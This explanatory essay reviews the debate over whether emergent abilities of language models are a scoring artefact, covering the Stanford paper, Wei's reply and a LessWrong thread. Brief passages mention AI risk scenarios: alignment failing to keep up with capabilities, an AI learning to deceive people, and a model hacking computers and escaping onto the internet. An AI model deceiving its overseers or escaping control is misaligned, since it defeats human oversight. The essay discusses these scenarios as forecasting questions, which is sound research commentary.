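# The LessWrong debate over whether emergent abilities of language models are a mirage

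## The sudden-jump arguments and what the paper was said to do to them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. From 2020 onwards, researchers reported that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, were missing in smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. They called these emergent abilities. In April 2023, the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models, not from a sudden change in the models themselves.

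Several arguments about danger from AI rely on sudden jumps in ability, so people outside machine learning soon read the paper too. On 2 May 2023 Matthew Barnett linked to it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and readers there disagreed about how much it affected those arguments.

### Tokens, perplexity, scale and metrics

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. It writes an answer by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely candidates. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The formula is exp(−(1/n)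 Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the n tokens that actually came next.

Scale means the size of a model or of its training. Researchers measure it by counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that the training took. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Perplexity falls smoothly as scale goes up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss, follows a steady curve over more than seven orders of magnitude.

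Most people care more about whether a language model can add, translate or write working code than about its perplexity. Measuring those abilities requires a metric, a rule that turns the model's answers into a score. One common metric, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. Scores of this kind can stay flat for a long time while perplexity keeps falling.

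### What counts as an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. When performance is plotted against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by "simply extrapolating" from the smaller models.

That conclusion is separate from the definition. A jump can be sharp and still predictable if researchers can foresee it by measuring something else in small models. Schaeffer and colleagues also divide the idea into sharpness and unpredictability.

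Arithmetic was the standard example of a sudden jump. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters), so the threshold for an ability can differ between model families.

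The Word in Context test, which checks whether a model understands how a word is being used, makes a better case for unpredictability. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, which showed that the researchers had misread GPT-3's flat scores.

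A linkpost brought this paper to LessWrong in 2022. The person who posted it had previously argued against the view that AI would one day cross a threshold of general intelligence and take off. The poster did not think the paper settled that debate, but took it as strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. So a sceptic about sudden takeoff had counted emergence as evidence for the other side a year before anyone tried to refute it.

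Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection, warning that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six of the tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved even in small models whose scores had not yet risen. They thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer. They added that they could not use the smooth loss curves to predict the scale at which the score would jump.

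### Three arguments from sudden jumps

Sudden-jump arguments are arguments that AI is riskier because important abilities may appear abruptly or without warning. By 2023, people were making three such arguments, which depend on different assumptions.

The simplest argument is that developers may get no warning of a dangerous ability. Suppose they test a model, find that it cannot break into computer systems, and release it. If abilities can appear between one size and the next with no sign beforehand, they learn little from that test about the model's successor. Schaeffer and colleagues mention in their introduction the worry that larger models might one day gain dangerous capabilities "without warning". The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* raised it too when they called for a six-month halt and a step back from a race to "ever-larger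 unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The argument depends on such abilities being hard to forecast. It would be much weaker if someone could work out from small models the scale at which a dangerous ability will arrive, even if it arrived abruptly.

A different argument concerns how fast AI would transform the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the change would be gradual, because before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have changed a great deal. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The opposing camp expects "foom", a leap from modest to overwhelming capability in very little time, perhaps because an AI improves itself. Christiano responded to their reasons one by one. One reason,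 listed under the heading "'Understanding' is discontinuous", was that understanding of the world "tends to click", going from hardly any to nearly all, since everything connects with everything else. Christiano replied that the argument was not yet clear and that there might be nothing in it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of foom, commented on the essay line by line in September 2021, and MIRI (2021), Yudkowsky's research institute, published the commentary that November with a chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree even about what the argument is. Yudkowsky answered "No" to the sentence about clicking and argued instead that evolution trained our ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit other monkeys, that the resulting core of abilities turned out to generalise to building spaceships, and that AI research might hit upon a similar core.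 But Yudkowsky added that one could look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and remark how much "just seemed to simultaneously click".

In the same commentary, Yudkowsky granted in advance much of what the Stanford paper would later show. Yudkowsky wrote that there is always some step in a process "which is continuous on some level", but that the consequences can still be discontinuous. The example was a nuclear pile, where raising the neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 is a tiny change to the pile but has a huge effect on its output. Christiano held that models "get better continuously as you scale them up", and expected that once AI output matched human output, it would take something like a year, not weeks, to become twice as impactful. Smooth benchmark curves fit Christiano's view and weaken Yudkowsky's aside about GPT-3, but Yudkowsky's main argument was about general intelligence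 and its effects on the world, and few benchmarks measure either.

The argument about a sudden takeoff is separate from the one about testing. An unforeseen ability could do harm without a takeoff, and a takeoff could follow from abilities that everyone had watched improve. The two arguments are easy to merge because both involve a lack of warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that with a sudden foom "there won't be much warning".

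The "sharp left turn" is a different argument, despite its name. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, named it in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. Alignment, in this literature, means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Soares predicts that at some point an AI will begin to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields like physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will not generalise with it. The analogy is again human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but when people became able to reason about that goal, they did not adopt it, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so systems tend to become more capable, while nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones the designers wanted. He adds in a footnote that none of this requires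 an AI to improve itself.

Soares's post describes capabilities that "leap forward" and the "sharply kinked" curves that humans produced when they arrived among the other animals. But the problem he raises would remain if capabilities grew smoothly and alignment still fell behind. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022) broke the argument into separate claims and marked as optional the claim that capabilities generalise in a discrete jump. The main dispute is over whether capabilities generalise farther than alignment, and a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets out the case that alignment generalises farther.

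### Barnett's two claims

Barnett (2023) linked to the paper in a post of the same title, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reproduced the abstract, and gave two reasons the result seemed important.

One was that if abilities are predictable, people can forecast when the dangerous ones will come "rather than being taken by surprise". Barnett thought this strengthened the case for creating many benchmarks and measuring how scores on them change with scale. Much of the argument in the comments was over whether the paper had shown that abilities are predictable.

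The other argument was about takeoff. Barnett took the result as "some evidence" against the idea that "understanding is discontinuous" and that important abilities will suddenly click together at some level. He called this "a very loose description" of one of the main intuitions behind foom. He needed that hedge because "understanding is discontinuous" is Christiano's heading for a view that Yudkowsky had declined to accept in that form. Still, Yudkowsky had pointed to things clicking for GPT-3, and the paper does count somewhat against that remark. Barnett did not mention the sharp left turn.

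### Headlines and a disclaimer

Six days later, the university publicised the paper. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article by Katharine Miller for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, drops the question mark from the paper's title. Miller opens with the pause letter and the fear of unpredictable models it expressed, and reports Schaeffer's view that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Under the subheading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", Miller tells readers not to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and quotes Schaeffer: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

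This goes much further than Barnett did. The paper re-scored language models on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and added some demonstrations with image models. Applying its findings to AGI requires a metric for AGI, or for whatever makes AGI dangerous, and the article doesn't give one.

Miller also writes that emergent properties are "sometimes called 'sharp left turns'" because their graphs change so abruptly, but Soares had given that name to the moment when capabilities outrun alignment. The mix-up is understandable, since a curve that runs flat and then rises steeply does turn left. Anyone who learned the term from the Stanford article would reasonably suppose that a change of metric had refuted Soares's argument too. Schaeffer and colleagues may have encouraged this a little by citing the two *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* posts among works on dangerous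 capabilities arriving "without warning".

The press returned to the story in February 2024. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* included dissenting views. Koyejo said that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied that the paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic said that some jumps remain even on continuous metrics. Wired then reprinted the article, replacing the question in the headline with a statement that the abilities are a mirage. By 25 March, the Christian discussion site Sharper Iron had repeated Wired's summary, in which the jumps are "neither surprising nor unpredictable", in *‘AI’ Large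 Language Models’ Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2024).

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, drew the most reassuring conclusion from the paper. Ng's letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024) cites it in support of the view that AI abilities, including the ability to deceive, grow gradually. Ng is sure that if AI learns to deceive people deliberately, they will notice "from far away" and have "plenty of time" to stop it, provided developers keep testing and monitoring their systems. But the paper plots performance against model size, and Ng's claim is about time. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so a developer can cover a long stretch of a smooth curve in a single release.

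Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful in their discussion section. They stress that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They write that the abilities reported in four earlier papers "might likely be a mirage" (this is the wording of the version dated 22 May 2023, two weeks after the Stanford article). But in the preceding section, where they compare their work with other people's, they call metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", without limiting the claim to past reports. Readers have tended to remember the stronger version. In slides for a Stanford seminar in March 2026, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group gives the paper's answer to "Is this real?" as "no".

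The paper's discussion section lists four implications and does not discuss AGI or takeoff. First, benchmark designers should treat the choice of task and the choice of metric as separate. Second, they should consider how a metric transforms the per-token error rate and collect enough test data to suit it. Third, people who announce new abilities should control for the very large number of combinations of task, metric and model they could have examined. Fourth, companies that keep models and outputs private make such claims harder to check.

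## What re-scoring the same answers showed

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how a steadily improving model would score under different metrics. They then tested these predictions by scoring the answers of existing language models in more than one way, without training new ones.

### How a smooth loss can produce a jump

The derivation starts from the steady fall in cross-entropy loss. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss per token as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. They chose this power law for illustration and don't depend on that exact formula. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so reversing the logarithm gives the chance of getting one token right:

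p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, like an L-digit sum in which each digit is one token. Exact match, which the paper mostly calls accuracy, gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, that happens with probability p^L. Token edit distance instead counts the single-token changes it would take to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers that are too long or too short, the expected count is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

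| Chance p of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

When p increases from 0.3 to 0.5, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer, but its exact-match score barely rises. When p increases from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes a further 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, and its exact-match score rises by 30 points.

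A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.3, a model gets about one answer in 410 completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. They also give a third cause: researchers test too few large models, so a plot can go from low to high with nothing in between.

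Under the power law, lengthening the answer from one token to L tokens moves the exact-match curve to the right by a factor of L^(1/|α|) in model size. The curve doesn't get steeper on the usual plot, where model size is on a logarithmic axis. For a one-token answer, token edit distance is 1 − p, which is the exact-match curve upside down. Miranda said in an AIhub interview (2024) that it was "fascinating" that the formula gave sharp jumps even at length one. Whether a plot shows a jump therefore depends a good deal on where the tested models fall on the curve. With a five-token answer, small models can be on the flat part of the exact-match curve but already on the slope of the token edit distance curve.

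The authors admit that the formula is rough. They write in a footnote that "the independence assumption is not true", and in the appendix they call a constant error rate per token "empirically false". When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every digit right or every digit wrong, exact match would equal p, so the first row of the table would read 30% instead of 0.2%. The formula shows how smooth improvement could produce a jump, but it takes experiments to show whether the reported jumps arose that way.

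### Arithmetic on four sizes of GPT-3

In March 2023, OpenAI let the public query four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they re-scored the same answers by token edit distance, the jump disappeared and performance improved steadily with model size. The number of errors also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as L(1 − p) implies.

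"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports exact-match scores on a larger set of test questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model gets each token right with probability p and a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. This result is stronger evidence against emergence than the first because it doesn't rely on a change of metric. An emergent ability is supposed to be absent in smaller models, but the smaller models here had a little of it.

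However, Schaeffer and colleagues tested only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Wei and colleagues had placed GPT-3's jump in arithmetic inside that gap, at 13 billion. The tasks in the two studies were not identical, but no metric could show from those four sizes whether performance changed abruptly within the gap.

### The BIG-Bench count and LaMDA

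For other companies' models, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had already scored many models. The paper argues that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under every reasonable metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used an emergence score from the BIG-Bench paper to search for jumps. The score divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next, so a curve that is flat except for one big jump scores high. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. Since a high score only suggests a jump, the paper also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics.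 More than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or multiple choice grade, which gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

The paper's 22 May 2023 version and its conference version both give 39 metrics. Stanford HAI's article gives 29, of which 25 showed no emergence, and *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* in Communications of the ACM repeats those figures.

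The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the 39 metrics, such as "gender_minority_stereotype_score" and "targets_reached", seem to have been built for particular tasks, and a metric that few tasks use has few chances to show a jump. It would be fairer to compare how often each metric shows emergence among the tasks that use it. Brian King (2024) reported that a discussion group at the Austin ML Journal Club could not tell how the authors derived a cutoff for "possible" emergence from the spread of emergence scores. The group was also puzzled that the metric labelled accuracy showed no jumps here, since the authors had described it as prone to them.

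"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" then tested whether changing the metric would remove a jump. It used the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, which are included in BIG-Bench, and took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade. It re-scored those answers with the Brier score, the squared error between the probabilities a model gives and what is true. The jumps disappeared, which may be because the Brier score registers small changes in probability gradually. On a two-option question, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the right option goes from 0 to 1 under multiple choice grade, while its Brier score barely changes.

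But a Brier score can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better even though it is no better at telling which answer is right. The paper argues that only a drop below 0.75 should count as progress on the task. On this view, part of LaMDA's smooth curve could come from small models becoming less overconfident while still guessing. I think this is a serious objection to the LaMDA test, but it does not affect the arithmetic results.

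### Making jumps in vision models

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh metric. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share stayed flat and then rose sharply as the networks grew.

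They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. The networks' performance improved smoothly when the researchers scored each character separately, but appeared to jump when they gave credit only for classifying a whole set correctly. Schaeffer explained the effect to Communications of the ACM with basketball. A group of players might make 88% of their shots on average. If passing requires 90%, almost all of them fail, but one more basket each can multiply the number who pass.

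Miranda compared this test to an intervention, in which researchers change one variable and observe the effect. The test shows that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but it cannot establish that metrics produced the jumps in language models, because those jumps might have more than one cause.

### Wei's reply

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergence, answered the critics later in 2023 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match but improves smoothly under another metric. He thinks the jump still matters, because for many tasks people want an exact answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Token edit distance supports his point. If the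 right answer is 378 and each digit is a token, 379 and 978 get the same score because each has one wrong token, even though 379 is much closer.

Wei also argues that changing the metric does not reveal smooth improvement on every task. On a BIG-Bench task that asks models to transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), even the cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. Wei and colleagues had reported this in 2022 for three tasks in which models write out an answer, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text.

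Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this. They argue in their appendix that BLEU and a version of ROUGE are sharp metrics, even though they give partial credit. In simulations, raising the error rate per token from 0.05 to 0.1 made the ROUGE score drop steeply. This doesn't explain the IPA task, where the loss itself has a kink, because their whole derivation assumes that the loss is smooth.

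Wei points to tasks on which performance falls across several model sizes and then rises sharply, and doubts that a different metric or plot would make such a curve look smooth or predictable. This is harder to explain with the formula than a flat line is, because p^L falls only when p falls. Either the model's chance of getting tokens right on that task fell too, or the formula leaves something out. Wei's other example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse this way than when they answer directly, but large ones do much better.

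Wei also responds to two complaints about the plots. One is that the logarithmic axis creates the jump. He redrew one of the 2022 plots on a linear axis and found the same spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The other is that the curve would be smooth if researchers tested enough sizes in between, since one extra parameter can hardly take a model from guessing to 90%. Wei finds this reasonable in theory, but replies that extending the flat part of the curve would still not predict the rise. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but he writes that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

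Wei's most important point for the argument about warnings is about surrogate metrics, which are smoothly changing scores used to predict another score that matters more. He agrees that a surrogate would be "very significant" if it could predict exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could, and the loss curves in the 2022 paper had not done so. He suggests testing this by measuring loss and exact match in a set of small models, predicting the loss of a large one, and converting that loss into a predicted exact-match score.

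### What the authors said later

The authors moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. In May 2023 they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also discuss a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law itself has breaks, and accept that "both explanations could be true". In a new section on limitations, they add that the best metric depends on what people prefer, and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds of its own.

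The closest thing to a reply to Wei's point about exact answers is Miranda's AIhub interview in April 2024. Miranda said that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because one mistake doesn't mean the pupil can't do mathematics. Miranda recommended metrics that are close to what people want but less prone to jumps. This is a good argument about how to describe what a model has learned, but it helps less when only complete success matters, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

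Koyejo put the claim more mildly to Quanta Magazine that February, saying that claims of emergence depend as much on how researchers choose to measure models as on how the models behave. By September, Schaeffer was less sure than he had sounded in the Stanford article. In Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he said that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether the abrupt changes come from the models or from the evaluations, and that "maybe you can" get emergent abilities. For him, the main lesson was that anyone predicting a model's capabilities has to consider how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have, all together.

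### Explaining a curve and forecasting one

Schaeffer and colleagues describe their tests as confirmed predictions. They predicted the shapes of curves, for example that a jump would vanish under a different metric. They did not fit a curve to the scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models and forecast the score of the largest. After seeing all the results, a researcher can try several metrics and keep one that rises smoothly. Readers on LessWrong argued over which metric anyone would have chosen in advance.

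Someone could use the formula to forecast a larger model's score by estimating p from small models, extending the curve to the larger one and raising the result to the power L. But when answers are long, a small error in p causes a large error in the forecast. For an answer of 50 tokens, a forecaster who expects p to be 0.99 will predict an exact-match score of about 60%. If p turns out to be 0.97, the score will be 22%.

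The forecast also assumes that success depends on p in a simple way. In its slides, the ReFORM Reading Group questions whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models had the same perplexity but, after a shift in the data, behaved very differently on the tasks that mattered.

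Even when an ability breaks down into simple steps, a forecaster has to know what the steps are. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the Stanford result to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who measures the height can predict the success. But many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a series of steps right, and people may not know how to separate those steps until someone has solved the task. In that case, researchers could predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

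## The arguments in the LessWrong thread

Commenters on Barnett's post mainly argued about whether anyone can pick the smooth metric before seeing the results, and whether that metric tracks anything people care about. Readers were still arguing over both questions in 2025.

### Choosing the metric in advance

One reader, who had not yet looked at the paper, thought it unreasonable to require a break in the curve before calling an ability emergent. To this reader, a score that follows a smooth S-curve, flat at first and then steep, seemed emergent enough. The reader suspected a mathematical trick, since a suitable change of scale makes any such curve look straight.

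A defender of the paper answered that the same trick can also bend a straight line into a jump, and then "emergent" means very little. The defender thought the central claim had always been that nobody could predict these abilities. They would be worried if language models were going to suddenly become competent at hacking into computers at 10²⁸ FLOP of training, more than 30,000 times what GPT-3 took, but much more worried if nobody could work out beforehand how much training it would take.

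That is the right contrast for the argument about warnings, and it clarifies Barnett's claim that people could forecast dangerous abilities. But Schaeffer and colleagues redrew curves for models that already existed, and nobody could read a figure like 10²⁸ off their plots.

The first reader made the same complaint, saying that straightening a curve is "wildly different" from predicting it. Any curve that only rises can be straightened. Suppose three models of increasing size score 1%, 5% and 60%. Under a new metric that converts those scores to one, two and three points, progress is perfectly steady. But nobody could have known to make 60% worth three points before testing the third model.

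The reader added that S-curves are very hard to predict before their inflection point, where they stop getting steeper. Two invented abilities show why. Let x be the amount of training on a logarithmic scale, and let the scores be

A(x) = 1/(1 + e^(6−x))

B(x) = 0.1/(1 + e^(3.7−x))

| x | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.63% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 12% | 5.7% |
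| 8 | 88% | 10% |

At x = 1, a test would need more than 100,000 questions to reliably distinguish the two abilities. By x = 8, the model has nearly mastered A but still fails at B nine times in ten. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores for B and fitted an S-curve that ends at 100% would predict a score of 84% at x = 8.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper about this problem, explains that early data reveal a lot about an S-curve's initial growth rate but very little about where it will level off or when it will turn. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to noisy simulated data and produced tables of the uncertainty to expect, given how much of the curve the data cover and how large the errors are. It also warns that fitting programs make a curve flatten as early and as low as they are allowed to, so someone forecasting a dangerous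 ability would tend to underestimate it.

Still, token edit distance uses information that exact match throws away, so the reader was wrong to suspect that it was just a relabelled exact-match score. Two models that both score zero on exact match can differ in how many tokens they get wrong, and that difference might help someone forecast how a larger model will do.

Another commenter accused the paper of choosing metrics to make known jumps disappear, and asked which rescaling a forecaster should use "without the benefit of hindsight". The commenter, who had collected early examples of emergence, wrote that nobody had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to show jumps, and that the researchers who first published most of the early examples had not highlighted them. In the commenter's account, the jumps appeared under accuracy, an obvious metric that people had chosen before they knew how scores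 would change with scale. Metrics such as token edit distance came afterwards, "a different one for each un-emergence", and people then advertised the result as evidence that emergence was predictable.

The complaint about advertising is fair, but the rest is less convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues used one replacement metric for written answers and another for multiple choice, not a new metric for every jump. Collecting examples also introduces bias, because someone who looks through hundreds of tasks for sudden jumps will find some by luck, even if nobody designed the tasks to show them. And the accusation doesn't affect the result from the larger arithmetic test, where the smaller models scored above chance on exact match itself.

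A defender replied that edit distance and the Brier score are nearly as natural as the metrics they replaced. Someone who had never heard of emergence might still want to give partial credit for a nearly correct answer. The defender suggested that researchers may have overlooked the idea because people don't normally grade students that way. Miranda's later comparison with a pupil who forgets to carry a one suggests that people do sometimes grade this way. The defender accepted that multiple choice grade is a fairly natural metric, but found exact match less natural and jumps that appear under it not very interesting. Wei would disagree, since people who ask for a sum usually want the exact answer.

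The defender also predicted that researchers who kept using edit distance and the Brier score would keep seeing progress without jumps on most benchmarks. If the prediction held, it would at least partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact. Two and a half years after the paper came out, a commenter asked what anyone had successfully predicted with these metrics in that time.

The prediction concerns the shape of future curves on the partial-credit metrics, so it would not have met that challenge even if it came true. The edit-distance curve can stay smooth while nobody knows when models will start getting whole answers right. Wei's proposed test, forecasting a large model's exact-match score from small models, would meet that challenge.

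### Whether the smooth metric tracks what matters

Another reader saw some value in the paper but did not know how to use a straight line whose relation to real tasks was unknown. For example, the reader did not know at what perplexity a model could rework a large program by itself, develop a new pathogen or improve its own training. The reader pasted in a long comment by Gwern, a writer known for essays on scaling, to support the point.

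Gwern had written it in 2021, after someone argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend in bits per character, a standard measure of text prediction closely related to perplexity. Gwern objected that a score of 0.80 doesn't explain why a model is useful there but largely useless at 0.90. In an imaginary interview, Gwern asks a forecaster at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve well-known benchmarks, and which ability will come next. The forecaster doesn't know, but can always extend the trend line. Gwern suspected that the curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of S-curves, which would hide the arrival of any one ability.

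Yudkowsky took Gwern's side in the 2021 discussion and compared the gradualists' reasoning to a shell game, in which they point to a smooth trend underneath some abilities that improve in jumps, then tell people to expect AGI's visible effects to be smooth too. He granted that someone could predict the jumps from the trend if they had watched the same history on other planets and knew where on the trend line each jump fell.

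Their opponents asked for a bet. They argued that if visible abilities jump while the underlying measures don't, Yudkowsky should be able to name such an ability, define a measure of it and predict a jump. One of them also thought it suspicious that the things that improved smoothly were always easy to measure, while those that jumped were hard to measure, and cited Google's paper on its chatbot, in which perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were. So researchers can sometimes connect perplexity to a quality that people value, although a chatbot's conversation is very different from hacking.

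Gwern's complaint was about perplexity, while Schaeffer and colleagues had re-scored particular tasks, which are closer to what people care about. Building on that difference, a defender in the 2023 thread argued that someone could design a good benchmark for hacking, find a metric for it that improves predictably with scale, and work out how much training a model would need to reach any given level.

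The sceptical reader replied that they had not seen this. In past attempts, they said, either the benchmark was not very smooth or it stopped tracking the real task at an unexpected time. The reader conceded that nobody seemed to have tried very hard. The defender agreed and added that researchers had few high-quality benchmarks even for mathematics.

Asked for examples, the reader gave four from memory, without charts:

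- Go programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from the results of games, had seemed hard to forecast.
- So had the point at which chain-of-thought reasoning starts to help language models.
- Language models' results on various arithmetic tasks had not seemed informative either.
- AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had arrived with "basically no precursor", and earlier forecasts had said little about when it would come.

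Only some of these examples count against the paper. In Go, a difference in Elo rating converts directly into a chance of winning, which is already what people want to know. Forecasters had trouble because the trend changed. Gwern mentions that programs using the older search method had stalled, and that by 2021 this method alone still could not match human champions. AlphaFold was likewise a new system rather than a larger version of an old one. Both cases suggest that forecasts fail when somebody invents a better method, whichever metric is used. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored arithmetic itself, so each side could cite it as support.

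The most relevant example is chain of thought, which hurts small models and helps large ones. Accuracy with and without it could both change gradually as models grow, and the advice on whether to use it would still reverse at the size where it starts to help. To predict that size, someone would have to think of testing small models with a technique that makes them worse.

Another commenter suggested watching the order in which abilities appear. Language models seem to learn grammar before meaning, and other abilities might also appear in a fixed order, perhaps one resembling the development of animals and children. People could then judge how far away a later ability was from which ones had already appeared. The commenter later became less confident in this idea, because the order probably depends on the training data. GPT-4, for example, was trained mostly on text and seemed to lack the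 spatial awareness that animals acquire early.

### Abilities that are all or nothing

Scores on even a good benchmark may rise gradually while the danger rises suddenly. One commenter gave the example of designing a pathogen. People could probably tolerate an AI that completes nine-tenths of the design, but one that finishes it could kill them, so a score that gives partial credit misdescribes the harm.

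It may still help people predict the harm. Another reader made this point about tasks that require every token in a long sequence to be correct. The reader said such tasks matter, but that the paper supports forecasters who trust straight lines on graphs. A forecaster who can measure success on each step of such a task could predict success on the whole task.

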